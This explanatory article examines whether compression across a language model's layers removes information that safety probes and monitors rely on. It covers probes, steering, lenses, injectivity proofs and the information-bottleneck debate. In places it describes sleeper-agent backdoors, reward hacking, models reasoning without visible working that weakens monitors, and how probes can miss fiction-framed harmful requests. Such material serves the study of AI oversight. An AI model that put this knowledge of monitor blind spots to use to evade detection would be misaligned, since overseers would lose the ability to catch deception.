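# Does representational compression remove or preserve safety-relevant information in language models?

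## Where a language model compresses, and what safety tools read

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces a score for every possible next word or word fragment. The network has many layers, often several dozen, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every fragment of the input. AI safety researchers have learned to extract facts from hidden states, such as whether a request is harmful or an answer is deceptive. Safety-relevant information means facts like these, about the input or about the model's own processing.

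Compression loosely means that hidden states vary in fewer ways, or carry less of the input, than before. A model that discards information while computing the next word may discard facts that a safety tool needs, and a detector attached to one layer could miss a deception that another layer represents plainly. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that the usual way to choose where to read the model is to search over layers and positions in the text for the spot that performs best.

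Most monitors of AI agents review an agent's actions and written reasoning. The UK government's AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties they depend on are weakening. In its tests, without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for earlier models, the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). When a model doesn't write down its reasoning, a monitor can examine only its actions and hidden states.

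Some detectors of the second kind already exist. In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), the interpretability company Goodfire reported a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which is gaming a task's scoring instead of doing the task. Goodfire also built real-time detectors for it.

### From prompt to token

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The split differs between models. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). A lookup table then turns each token into a starting vector, $h_0$, which is typically a few thousand numbers long.

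The vector passes through the layers in order. Each layer contains an attention module, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on one position at a time. Neither of them replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on, so that the hidden state after layer $\ell$, in the notation of Barez and colleagues, is

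$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the vector once the attention update has gone in. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step, normalisation.) Unrolled back to the beginning, the equation makes every hidden state equal to the starting vector plus everything that every layer so far has added. This running sum is the residual stream, and a hidden state is its value at one layer.

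Each layer adds its update to a sum, so a fact already in the sum stays there when later layers add theirs. Later layers can erase the fact only by adding something that cancels it, or by adding updates so large that a simple tool can no longer pick it out.

Attention lets each token's hidden state draw only on that token and earlier ones, so the state at the fifth token can't use information from the sixth. A model with 40 layers produces 4,000 hidden states for a 100-token prompt, one per layer for each token, and a safety tool commonly reads only one or a few of them. A fact missing from the last token's state may still be in an earlier token's state. Comparisons between models of different sizes use relative depth, a layer's position as a percentage of the total, because layer 20 is halfway through a 40-layer model but only a quarter of the way through an 80-layer one.

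After the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The results are the logits, one score per possible next token. The softmax function converts them into probabilities, and the program either samples a token according to those probabilities or takes the most likely one. It then appends the token to the text and runs the model again. The model computes logits at every position of the prompt, but only those at the last position determine the next token.

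### Reading a layer, and changing it

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts some property from a model's hidden states. To build a probe for harmful requests, a developer might gather several thousand prompts, label each one harmful or harmless, run them through the model, and save the hidden state $h$ at a chosen layer, often at the last token. Training then adjusts a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ so that the score $w^\top h + b$ is high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones. The language model does not change. The developer then judges the probe by its performance on prompts that were not used in training.

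Several metrics measure how well a probe detects harmful prompts, and they can disagree badly. On a test set of 1,000 prompts of which 50 are harmful, a probe that never raises an alarm has an accuracy (the share of correct verdicts) of 95%. A probe that flags 60 prompts and is right about 40 of them has an accuracy of 97%, which is hardly better. Its precision, the share of alarms that were justified, is 67%, and its recall, the share of harmful prompts it caught, is 80%. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.73 for this probe and zero for the one that never raises an alarm. Unlike accuracy and F1, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on the threshold above which the probe raises an alarm. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect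 ranking. Using the probe still requires choosing a threshold, and where harm is rare, even a probe with a high AUROC can raise many false alarms.

In a 2024 experiment that Barez and colleagues retell, MacDiarmid and colleagues used hidden states to detect the bad behaviour of a "sleeper agent", a model with a hidden dangerous policy that a trigger in the prompt sets off. They took pairs of short exchanges in which the model, asked whether it was doing something dangerous, answered yes or no, and subtracted the average hidden state of one group from that of the other. None of the pairs needed to contain the trigger or the bad behaviour. Scoring new prompts by how far their hidden states lay along the resulting direction identified the triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 99%. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggested that this worked because triggered and untriggered prompts lay so far apart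 in the model that many directions would have separated them. Deception that nobody planted may be harder to detect this way.

A good score can also come from the probe rather than the model. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in 2019, which is to retrain the probe on the same inputs with random labels. If the probe does nearly as well on these, it has enough capacity to memorise, and its success with the real labels is weak evidence about what the hidden states contain.

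The subtraction in the sleeper-agent experiment also produces steering vectors, which are vectors that a researcher adds to hidden states to change what the model does. For refusal, one collects requests that the model refuses and matched requests that it answers, averages the hidden states of each set at the same layer and position, and takes the difference:

$$v = \mathbb{E}[h_\ell \mid \text{refuses}] - \mathbb{E}[h_\ell \mid \text{complies}].$$

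While the model generates text, the researcher replaces $h_\ell$ with $h_\ell + \alpha v$. A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards refusal, a negative $\alpha$ pushes it away, and the size of $\alpha$ sets the strength. The same vector can also be used to measure how far a hidden state extends along it. Barez and colleagues caution that adding a vector may shift several features at once, and that a direction found on one kind of prompt may fail on another.

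A third tool, the logit lens, needs no labels or training. It multiplies a hidden state from an intermediate layer by $W_U$ as if it came from the last layer, which gives the tokens the model would favour if computation stopped there. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, explains that this is possible because all hidden states have the same shape. Lincroft and colleagues applied the lens to a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. At the token "Tower" after layer 20, "France" ranked first and "Paris" ranked third.

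Training fits only the final hidden state to $W_U$, however, and earlier states may hold their contents in a different format. This makes readings from early layers unreliable, so *The Latin Substrate* uses only the last ten layers, where the output is legible. The tuned lens addresses the problem by learning, for each layer, a matrix and an offset that translate its hidden states into the format of the last layer. It is trained to make the prediction from each translated state match the model's final prediction as closely as possible (*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, 2025). Because it is fitted to the final prediction, it can hide the intermediate steps. Both lenses also show only candidate next words, and a model may represent a request as harmful at a layer where no word with that meaning ranks near the top.

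### Three things called compression

The word has at least three meanings in this literature, and they belong to different depths.

One measure of compression is matrix entropy, which is high when a set of hidden states spreads evenly over many directions and low when a few directions account for most of the variation. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) found that in transformers that predict text from left to right, matrix entropy drops in the middle layers and recovers towards the output, a pattern known as the entropy valley. We can't infer from low entropy which facts the states still encode. For example, almost all the variation could lie along one direction while a small amount along a second still separated harmful from harmless requests, and a linear probe could then score perfectly on highly compressed states.

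The last layers are better described as specialising. Their output has to suit next-token prediction, and information that does not help with that may become faint or change format. Skean and colleagues tested the hidden states of every layer on 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts. In nearly every task some intermediate layer beat the last one, with average gains of 2% to 16%, and they suggest that the last layer can become "overly specialized" to the pretraining objective. Barez and colleagues report a similar 2026 finding by Gurnee and colleagues, who used the Jacobian lens, a relative of the logit lens that reads a hidden state by its average effect on the model's later output. In Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the readings were most informative between about 38% and 92% of relative depth; beyond that they collapsed towards the token the model was about to produce. Neither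 result proves that the late layers destroyed information, since we would equally expect both results if the information were still there in a form that these tools handle badly.

A language model also compresses at its output, where a hidden state of thousands of numbers becomes a list of logits and then a single token. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, showed models an image and asked whether it contained some object, with the answer limited to one word. A yes or no carries one bit, but the hidden states behind it held the colours, sizes and materials of objects that the question had never mentioned. Most of this information is lost after the unembedding matrix has produced the logits. A vocabulary usually has far more entries than a hidden state has numbers, so the complete list of logits can in principle hold about as much information as the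 normalised state it came from. Keeping only the top few logits loses some of that information, and picking a single token loses nearly all of it.

The phrase "later-layer compression" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the kind of compression. If it means a fall in matrix entropy, it is wrong for these models, because entropy is lowest in the middle layers and the states spread out again afterwards. If it means specialisation, it is a claim about where to attach a probe, and the best place could differ between detecting harmfulness and detecting a text's topic. If it means the narrowing at the output, it follows from arithmetic and mainly affects monitors that see only the model's output.

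### Present, readable, used

Suppose a user asks for a phishing email and presents the request as a scene in a crime novel. Hidden states in the model's middle layers represent the request as harmful, but the model writes the email anyway. What the model "knew" is too broad a question to answer, so it needs to be split into three narrower ones.

Information about whether a request is harmful can be present, readable or used. It is present at a given layer if an observer with unlimited computing power could use the hidden states there to tell harmful requests from harmless ones better than by guessing. This is information in Shannon's sense, and it counts however tangled the encoding is. Whether the information is readable depends on the method used to read it. A linear probe can pick up only what lies along a direction, and what a limited class of predictors can extract is called usable information.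 The information is used if the model's answer would have been different had this part of the hidden state been different. In the phishing case, the harmfulness is present and, if a probe flags it, readable. Any use the model made of it did not lead to a refusal.

The remedy depends on the case. If the layer under the probe no longer holds the information, the developer has to move the probe to another layer. If the information is there but tangled, a more flexible probe may be enough, though Barez and colleagues warn that a very flexible one can fit noise and seem to detect a property that isn't there. If the probe can read the information but the model doesn't use it, the monitor still works as intended when the model fails to refuse, and can block the email.

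A linear probe can fail even when the information is present, because the encoding may be nonlinear or the training data poor. A successful probe shows that something correlated with the label is readable, but this may not be the label itself. For example, if most of the harmful training prompts mention weapons, the probe may have learned to detect weapons and will fail to flag a phishing email. Success also does not show that the model uses the information, since a hidden state can contain information that no later layer uses. As Fedzechkina and colleagues stress about their own method, probing measures whether information is available in a representation, not whether it has any effect.

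To find out about use, one has to interfere. Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another. Lincroft and colleagues took the layer-20 state at "Tower", the one that the logit lens had rendered as "France", and put it in the corresponding place in a prompt about the Colosseum; the model, which had been going to answer "Rome", answered "Paris". That state was sufficient to change the answer. Amnesic probing, a method of Elazar and colleagues from 2021, goes the other way and removes something. It takes the probe's weight vector $w$ and subtracts from the hidden state its component along $w$,

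$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w,$$

after which the probe has nothing left to read, and the researcher watches whether the model behaves differently. If it does, the model probably relied on what went missing, provided that the subtraction did not damage something else along with it. If the phishing email comes out just as before, the result is harder to interpret. The model may never have used the fact, or it may have held a second copy in another direction or at another token.

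## What theorems say a later layer can lose

A layer computes its output from the previous layer's output, so it can't restore a fact about the prompt that the previous layer had completely lost. Information theory gives this idea an exact form. The entropy $H(Y)$ of a label $Y$, in bits, measures how uncertain an observer is about the label before seeing anything. The conditional entropy $H(Y \mid X)$ is the average uncertainty that remains once the observer has seen $X$. The difference is the mutual information, or Shannon information:

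$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X).$$

If half of all requests are harmful, the label "harmful" has an entropy of 1 bit, and hidden states that settle the question every time carry 1 bit about it. The data processing inequality, which Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, state for any function $t$, is

$$I(t(X);Y) \le I(X;Y).$$

Each layer computes its hidden states from those of the previous layer, so it carries at most as much information about harm as the previous layer does. The amount of this information therefore never increases from the prompt to the logits.

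The inequality allows information to be lost but doesn't require it. Equality holds whenever $t$ sends different inputs to different outputs, because an observer with unlimited computing power can then undo $t$. The inequality is satisfied both by a function that reverses the order of the numbers in a vector, which loses nothing, and by one that always returns zero, which loses everything. To find out whether a transformer loses information, we have to look at the functions its layers compute.

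The inequality also applies to the states at all token positions taken together. Through attention, the last token's state at layer 20 can take in information from other tokens' states at layer 19, so it can hold a fact that the last token's state at layer 19 did not. A probe that reads only the last token may therefore become more accurate at later layers without violating the inequality.

### Different prompts, different states

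Some parts of a transformer look as though they must lose information. Normalisation gives almost the same output for a vector and for its double, and attention averages many vectors into one. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, nevertheless proved that a transformer as a whole almost surely keeps all its possible prompts apart. Write $r(s;\theta)$ for the final-layer hidden state at the last token of prompt $s$, in a model with parameters $\theta$. After $T$ steps of training, with probability one over the random starting parameters,

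$$s \neq s' \implies r(s;\theta_T) \neq r(s';\theta_T).$$

A function with this property is injective. A case in which two different prompts share a state is a collision.

The theorem concerns models that predict text from left to right. It assumes a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, so the number of possible prompts is finite. Each hidden state must contain at least four numbers and each layer must have at least one attention head, conditions that every practical model meets. The starting parameters must be drawn from a probability distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and training must consist of finitely many gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Every component must also be real-analytic, meaning that near any point it equals a convergent power series. Nikolaou and colleagues looked up the activation functions in 18 model families, including Llama,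 Qwen and DeepSeek, and all of the functions were real-analytic.

The proof begins with two different prompts, $s$ and $s'$, and the squared distance between their states,

$$D(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2.$$

Sums, products, exponentials and compositions of real-analytic functions are real-analytic, and a transformer consists of such operations, so $D$ is real-analytic in the parameters. A real-analytic function equals zero either everywhere or only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume, just as a curve in a plane has no area. If even one setting of the parameters separates the two prompts, then $D$ equals zero only on a set of measure zero.

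Nikolaou and colleagues construct such a setting by hand. If the prompts differ in length or in their last token, they switch off all the layers and give the last positions of the two prompts different starting vectors. If the prompts differ only earlier, they set one attention head so that the last position attends almost entirely to the first mismatch and copies information about the token there. The parameters at which $s$ and $s'$ collide therefore form a set with no volume. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, and finitely many such sets together still have no volume, so randomly drawn starting parameters avoid them all with probability one.

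Training could still undermine this if it moved many different starting points into the collision set. A gradient step maps $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta)$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss and $\eta$ the step size. The Jacobian determinant of this map is the local factor by which it scales volumes, and the map can flatten a region with volume into a set without volume only where that determinant is zero. The determinant is also real-analytic, and Nikolaou and colleagues calculate that it is positive when all parameters are zero, so it vanishes only on a set without volume. Everywhere else the step is locally reversible. The parameters therefore still have a density after any finite number of steps. The argument also works for training on small batches of data, in any order.

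Some exceptions are easy to build. If two vocabulary items have the same starting vector, swapping one for the other does not change the model's internal states. Rounding numbers to a coarse grid can also merge states. The proof does not cover activation functions with a kink, such as ReLU.

The proof also assumes a learned vector for each position, as in GPT-2. Llama and Mistral models instead use rotary encodings, which affect only how strongly tokens attend to one another. If a prompt to such a model repeats a single token, with no start-of-text token in front, every attention average runs over identical vectors. The prompts "no" and "no no" therefore have exactly the same final state, whatever the parameters. These models usually place a start-of-text token before the prompt, which removes this case.

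The original theorem covers the last layer and plain gradient descent. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) is more useful for studying what later layers lose because it treats each layer separately. At any given layer, either some pair of prompts collides for every setting of the parameters, as in the "no no" case, or almost no setting produces a collision. The result also covers Adam, the optimiser used to train most language models, if its updates are smooth and exact. It does not cover gradient clipping or low-precision training, both of which are common.

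*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) extends the result to the states at all token positions, and concludes that steered states almost surely match no real prompt. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches a proof that the full next-token distribution also identifies the prompt. Under the same idealised assumptions, the unembedding matrix and the softmax therefore lose no information about the prompt.

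### Looking for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions in trained models. They sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, two other large text collections and a set of Python code, and compared the last-token states of every pair, about 5 billion in all. They found no collisions at any layer of any model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart at the first layer, 0.129 at the middle layer and 0.620 at the last, while the threshold for a collision was $10^{-6}$. The closest pairs they inspected were near-duplicates, typically code that differed only in trailing blank lines. In a harder test, they took the ten prompts with the closest states and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. This produced more than 343 billion pairs for the small model Gemma3-1B, and none collided.

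In a test that bears more directly on specialisation in the last layers, they took 10,000 random 50-token passages from Wikipedia and ended each with the same unfinished sentence about a quick brown fox, so that the next word was always "dog". A last layer that kept only what it needed to predict the next word could have mapped all 10,000 to the same state. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest states were 6.227 apart at the last layer, compared with 0.046 at the first.

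The distances are not scaled by vector length, and hidden states tend to grow longer as layers add their updates, so these numbers do not show that later layers separate prompts better. When von Strauss measured separation in Llama-3 and Qwen models and divided out this growth, the separation stayed roughly stable from layer to layer.

States can also lose dimensions without merging. In GPT-2 Small, Nikolaou and colleagues estimated the states' intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary locally. This dimension fell from 20.8 at the first layer to 15.6 at the eleventh of twelve, while the average smallest distance between states rose from 1.9 to 3.9. These distances are also unscaled, but the states did remain distinct as their dimension fell.

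The theorem treats numbers as exact, but real computers store them with limited precision. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) proves that a finite-precision transformer can distinguish only a finite number of inputs. A hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in total, and picking one token from a vocabulary of about 128,000 takes about 17 bits. By this rough calculation, beyond about 3,900 tokens there are more possible prompts than possible last-token states, so some prompts must produce the same state. Most of those prompts are gibberish, and ordinary text needs far fewer bits per token, so the limit for real documents is much higher.

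Distinct states can also be very close together. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) derives an upper bound on the distance between the last-token states of two prompts that share a long text and end in the same token. The bound shrinks in proportion to the length of the shared text, so one harmful sentence at the start of a long, innocent document may barely change the last token's state. Coarse rounding can erase such small differences. Von Strauss found no collisions at full precision or when he rounded the hidden states to 8 bits, but at 4 bits he found a modest number, mostly in the deeper layers.

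### What an injective model knows about harm

Suppose that a label is a function of the prompt, $Y = g(s)$. "This request is harmful" is such a label once someone has fixed a rule for applying it. If the model is injective at a layer, an observer with unlimited computing power can find the one prompt that produces a given state and apply $g$ to it. No uncertainty remains, and

$$I(r(s);Y) = H(Y).$$

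The same reasoning applies to facts about the model's own processing, because the weights are fixed and so everything the model computes before it samples a token is a function of the prompt. The hidden state also carries exactly as much information as the prompt does about labels that the prompt doesn't determine, such as whether a user who asks about picking locks is a burglar.

Under the theorem's assumptions, no layer loses any safety-relevant information in Shannon's sense. When a probe fails, Nikolaou and colleagues write, "it is not because the information is missing." This is correct but gives very little help to someone building a probe. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Conditional probing* that if a language model's representation of sentences is injective, a code that assigns each sentence its own integer carries the same Shannon information about any property.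 Nobody could train a linear probe for harmfulness on those integers. Injectivity also does not show whether the model uses the information.

### Recovering the prompt

How hard it is to recover a prompt from its hidden states depends on which states one has. Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm, SIPIT, that needs one layer's states at every position. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so SIPIT tries candidate tokens until one reproduces that state. It then uses the known first token to find the second in the same way, and continues through the prompt. This takes at most $T|\mathcal{V}|$ trials for a prompt of $T$ tokens and a vocabulary of $|\mathcal{V}|$, and SIPIT uses gradients to try the likely tokens first. On 100 20-token prompts, it recovered every token exactly from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small in 28 seconds on average, while trying tokens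 in random order took more than an hour.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried a different search on the same problem. It adjusts a continuous vector at each position and converts it to a token only at the end. From the last-layer states of GPT-2 Small, they recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts exactly, and 97.5% when they gave the search more steps and let it check 10,000 candidate tokens instead of 2,000. Most failures involved frequent function words, whose starting vectors lie close together, while content words were recovered almost perfectly. On a common set of 100 prompts, SIPIT was at least 27 times faster and made no errors, so the other method's errors came from its search and not from information missing from the hidden states.

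Both methods use the model's weights and read one vector per prompt token, whereas a typical probe reads a single vector in total. The theorem implies that the last token's final state alone identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient way of recovering the prompt from it to future work. Badger (2026) tried to learn one in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*. He froze a language model and trained a separate decoder network to reconstruct the original text from the last token's final state, with a training budget of about a day on one Nvidia H100. With a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the decoder got 34.8% of the tokens right for 16-token inputs and 5.3% for 512-token inputs. With Qwen 3 0.6B, it got 35.7% and 5.6%.

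In Badger's smaller experiments on 512-token texts, a decoder attached to a model with random weights reached 4.7%, so at that length decoders extracted little from the trained models' states. Weak decoders alone don't explain this, because transformers that Badger trained from the start to store their input in a single vector and reproduce it recovered 95.4% of the tokens in 256-token texts. He concludes that ordinary language models retain "not very much" of their input. This is compatible with the injectivity theorem, since he accepts that language models give each input in a finite dataset its own state. His claim is about usable information, meaning what a decoder can extract with a realistic amount of computing.

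### Information for an observer with limits

Xu and colleagues gave usable information its exact definition. They fix a set $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the observer may use, for instance all logistic regressions. (This $\mathcal{V}$ has nothing to do with the vocabulary.) Each predictor $f$ takes an input $x$ and assigns a probability $f[x](y)$ to each possible label $y$. The uncertainty that remains for this observer is the smallest average log loss that any permitted predictor can approach,

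$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\right].$$

Usable information is the reduction in that loss which the input makes possible,

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X),$$

where $\varnothing$ means that the predictor sees no input. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, this is Shannon information again. With a smaller $\mathcal{V}$, the quantity matches what a probe measures. It is also much easier to estimate. Attempts to measure Shannon information in trained networks have led to a long dispute, whereas for simple families of predictors the error in an estimate of usable information shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of examples.

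The data processing inequality does not hold for usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which carries as much Shannon information about the sender's plans as the original text because anyone with unlimited computing power can decrypt it. A program that can only analyse ordinary language gets almost nothing from the encrypted version and a great deal from the decrypted one. Decryption therefore raises usable information and encryption lowers it, though neither changes the Shannon information.

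A language model's layers can make a property more or less accessible. Pimentel and colleagues proposed in 2020 that probing estimates Shannon information. On that view, probing looks pointless, because by the data processing inequality a hidden state cannot contain more information about a label than the sentence itself. Hewitt and colleagues replied that the interesting question is how accessible a model's computation has made a property, and that estimating Shannon information was never the purpose of probing.

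### A fact that a linear probe can no longer read

A two-bit example shows how usable information can disappear while Shannon information stays the same. Let $h$ be 1 if a request is harmful and $b$ be 1 if the user presents it as fiction. Suppose $h$ and $b$ are independent fair coin flips. One layer holds $(h, b)$. The next holds $(c, b)$, where $c = h \text{ XOR } b$, which is 1 when exactly one of $h$ and $b$ is 1.

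| Harmful ($h$) | Fiction ($b$) | First layer | Next layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 0 | 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

All four states in the last column differ, so the second layer still determines $h$, and the Shannon information about harm is 1 bit at both layers. At the first layer, logistic regression puts a large weight on $h$ and its loss approaches zero, so its usable information is 1 bit.

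At the next layer it computes a score $z_{cb} = w_0 + w_1 c + w_2 b$ and turns the score into a probability of harm, $1/(1+e^{-z})$. With $\sigma(x) = \log_2(1 + e^{x})$, the loss is $\sigma(z)$ on a harmless request and $\sigma(-z)$ on a harmful one. The average over the four cases is

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\left[\sigma(z_{00}) + \sigma(z_{11}) + \sigma(-z_{10}) + \sigma(-z_{01})\right].$$

Because the score is linear, $z_{00} + z_{11} = z_{10} + z_{01}$, and the four arguments add up to zero. The function $\sigma$ is convex, so its average over the four arguments is at least its value at their average, $\sigma(0) = 1$ bit. No choice of weights therefore gives a lower average loss than a coin flip, and usable information falls from 1 bit to 0. AUROC is exactly 0.5 for every linear score. Accuracy can still reach 75%, since a linear rule that flags everything except $(0,0)$ is right in three cases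 out of four.

A slightly richer probe recovers $h$ completely. Since $h = c + b - 2cb$, logistic regression works if the product $cb$ is added as a third input. A network with two hidden units also works.

The example also shows how a probe can mislead its developer. If none of the training prompts is fiction, $b$ is always 0 and $c$ equals $h$. A linear probe on $c$ then scores perfectly in development but is wrong on every fictional request.

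The change can also be reversed, because another layer can recover $h$ by taking the XOR of $c$ and $b$. A probe's score can therefore collapse at one layer and recover at the next. To replace $h$ with $c$ in a residual stream, a layer would have to add exactly $b(1-2h)$ to the coordinate that held $h$, an update that depends on both bits. The example proves that such a loss is possible, but only experiments can show how often anything like it happens in trained models.

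### Testing for loss directly

Researchers usually look for loss by comparing a probe's scores at two layers, but this can miss it. Suppose a probe at an early layer catches only requests about weapons, one at a late layer catches only phishing, and both kinds of request are equally common. The two probes get the same score, even though the late layer has lost information about weapons requests that a probe could read at the early layer.

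Conditional probing, the method of Hewitt and colleagues, avoids this by giving one probe both representations. To test for loss between an earlier state $E$ and a later state $L$, one trains a probe on the two vectors joined end to end, and a second probe on $L$ joined to a vector of zeros. The difference in their log loss on held-out data estimates

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(E \to Y \mid L) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid L) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid L, E).$$

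If adding the earlier state improves the prediction, these probes can get something from it that they can't get from the later state. In the XOR example, a linear probe has a prediction loss of 1 bit with only the later layer, and its loss approaches zero with both layers, so the later layer has lost 1 bit of information that linear probes can use. For probes that can multiply two inputs, the same test finds no lost information. The result is always specific to a family of probes, which is what a developer who has already chosen a kind of probe needs.

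Hewitt and colleagues ran the test in the other direction, asking what deeper layers add to the input layer. They used linear probes for grammatical and other linguistic properties in two older models, ELMo and RoBERTa. Ordinary probing of RoBERTa had suggested that part-of-speech information decays in the later layers, but most of that decay disappeared when the probe also had the input layer. The deeper layers kept the information derived from context, and only the information already available in a word's input vector had faded. The effect was milder in ELMo. Between its two contextual layers, part-of-speech information fell from 0.20 to 0.16 bits with ordinary probing and from 0.22 to 0.20 bits when the probe also had the input layer. Adding the input layer did not change the trend across RoBERTa's layers for names or sentiment.

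## The information-bottleneck debate about whether networks discard input

A later layer can make a fact harder to read, but that doesn't mean training pushes it to do so. The best-known argument that training does is the information bottleneck, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed in 1999 as a definition of a good summary. Let $X$ be the input, $Y$ the target that the summary should help to predict, and $Z$ the summary itself, which in a neural network means the hidden states at one layer. The best summary minimises

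$$I(X;Z) - \beta I(Y;Z).$$

The first term measures how much information the summary retains about the input, and the second measures how much it carries about the target. $\beta$ sets how many bits about the input are worth retaining to gain one bit about the target. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020) explain in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* that a small $\beta$ favours compression and a large one favours detail. If $\beta$ is 1 or less, an empty summary is optimal. It scores zero, and no summary can score lower because $Z$ comes from $X$ alone, so $I(Y;Z)$ can't exceed $I(X;Z)$. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the best summary retains all the information the input contains about the target and nothing else.

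Suppose a prompt consists of two independent fair bits, $a$ and $h$. The bit $a$ determines the next token, and $h$ is 1 if the request is harmful. With the next token as the target, a summary that keeps both bits scores $2 - \beta$, and one that keeps only $a$ scores $1 - \beta$. Lower scores are better, so dropping $h$ improves the score by one bit for any $\beta$.

Compression could remove safety-relevant information because, if the target is the next token, anything that doesn't help predict it is a candidate for removal. In an email, the word after "Dear" is probably a name whether or not the email is phishing. Harmfulness matters more for predicting the start of the answer, since a model that has learned to refuse will begin differently if the request is harmful.

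Developers don't train language models on the information-bottleneck objective, which rewards a representation for discarding information about the input while keeping information about the target. They minimise the error in predicting the next token, which rewards only keeping information about the target. According to the theory, training still reduces the information kept about the input, and deeper layers retain less of it than earlier ones. Most of the dispute has been about how this information changes during training, but someone placing a probe needs to know how it changes from layer to layer.

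### Two phases in a small network

Tishby and Zaslavsky applied the information bottleneck to neural networks in 2015, and Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) tested it in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*. The task was to assign a yes-or-no label to 12-bit inputs, of which there are 4,096. The networks were tiny, with layers that narrowed from 12 neurons to 2, and used the activation function tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. To estimate mutual information, they divided this range into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each neuron's output fell into. They tracked each layer's information about the input and about the label in 50 networks with different random starting weights.

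For the first few hundred passes through the training data, called epochs, the layers gained information about the label. Over the following thousands of epochs, they lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this compression phase to the noise in stochastic gradient descent, which computes each update from a small batch of examples. Once the error is small, the updates are mostly noise, and on their account this noise removes details that the task doesn't need. They believed compression largely explains why deep networks work well on new inputs. In networks trained on only 5% of the inputs, however, compression also removed much of the information about the label.

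Saxe, Bansal and colleagues repeated the experiment with ReLU, an activation function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and the compression phase disappeared (*On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, 2019, first appeared in 2018). They saw the same contrast in larger networks for recognising handwritten digits, using a different estimator. The tanh networks compressed, while the ReLU networks compressed only in the final layer, which didn't use ReLU.

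A single neuron can show why tanh and ReLU give different results. Suppose the neuron computes $\tanh(wx)$ for inputs $x$ from a standard normal distribution, and its outputs are sorted into 30 bins. As the weight $w$ grows from zero, the outputs spread over more bins and the estimated information rises. By the time $w$ reaches 100, about 99% of the outputs fall in the two end bins, and the estimate has dropped to little more than 1 bit. With ReLU, half the inputs give zero, but the outputs for the other half keep spreading out as $w$ grows, so the estimate keeps rising.

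Saxe and colleagues also found comparable compression when they computed every update from the whole training set, so noise from small batches was not the main cause. Some of their networks generalised well without compressing.

In a further experiment, which matters more for safety tools, Saxe and colleagues trained networks on inputs in which only some dimensions were relevant to the task. The layers lost information about the irrelevant dimensions during training, even though their total information about the input could rise throughout. A network may therefore suppress a particular fact while every overall measure of compression shows its information about the input increasing.

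Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied on the public review site OpenReview that their critics had estimated mutual information incorrectly, and presented a ReLU network that showed both phases. Saxe and colleagues tried two more estimators and still did not find both phases. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) recount the exchange in *Information Bottleneck* and list 21 studies from a review by Geiger. Six observed compression, six did not, and nine had mixed results.

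### Bins measure clustering

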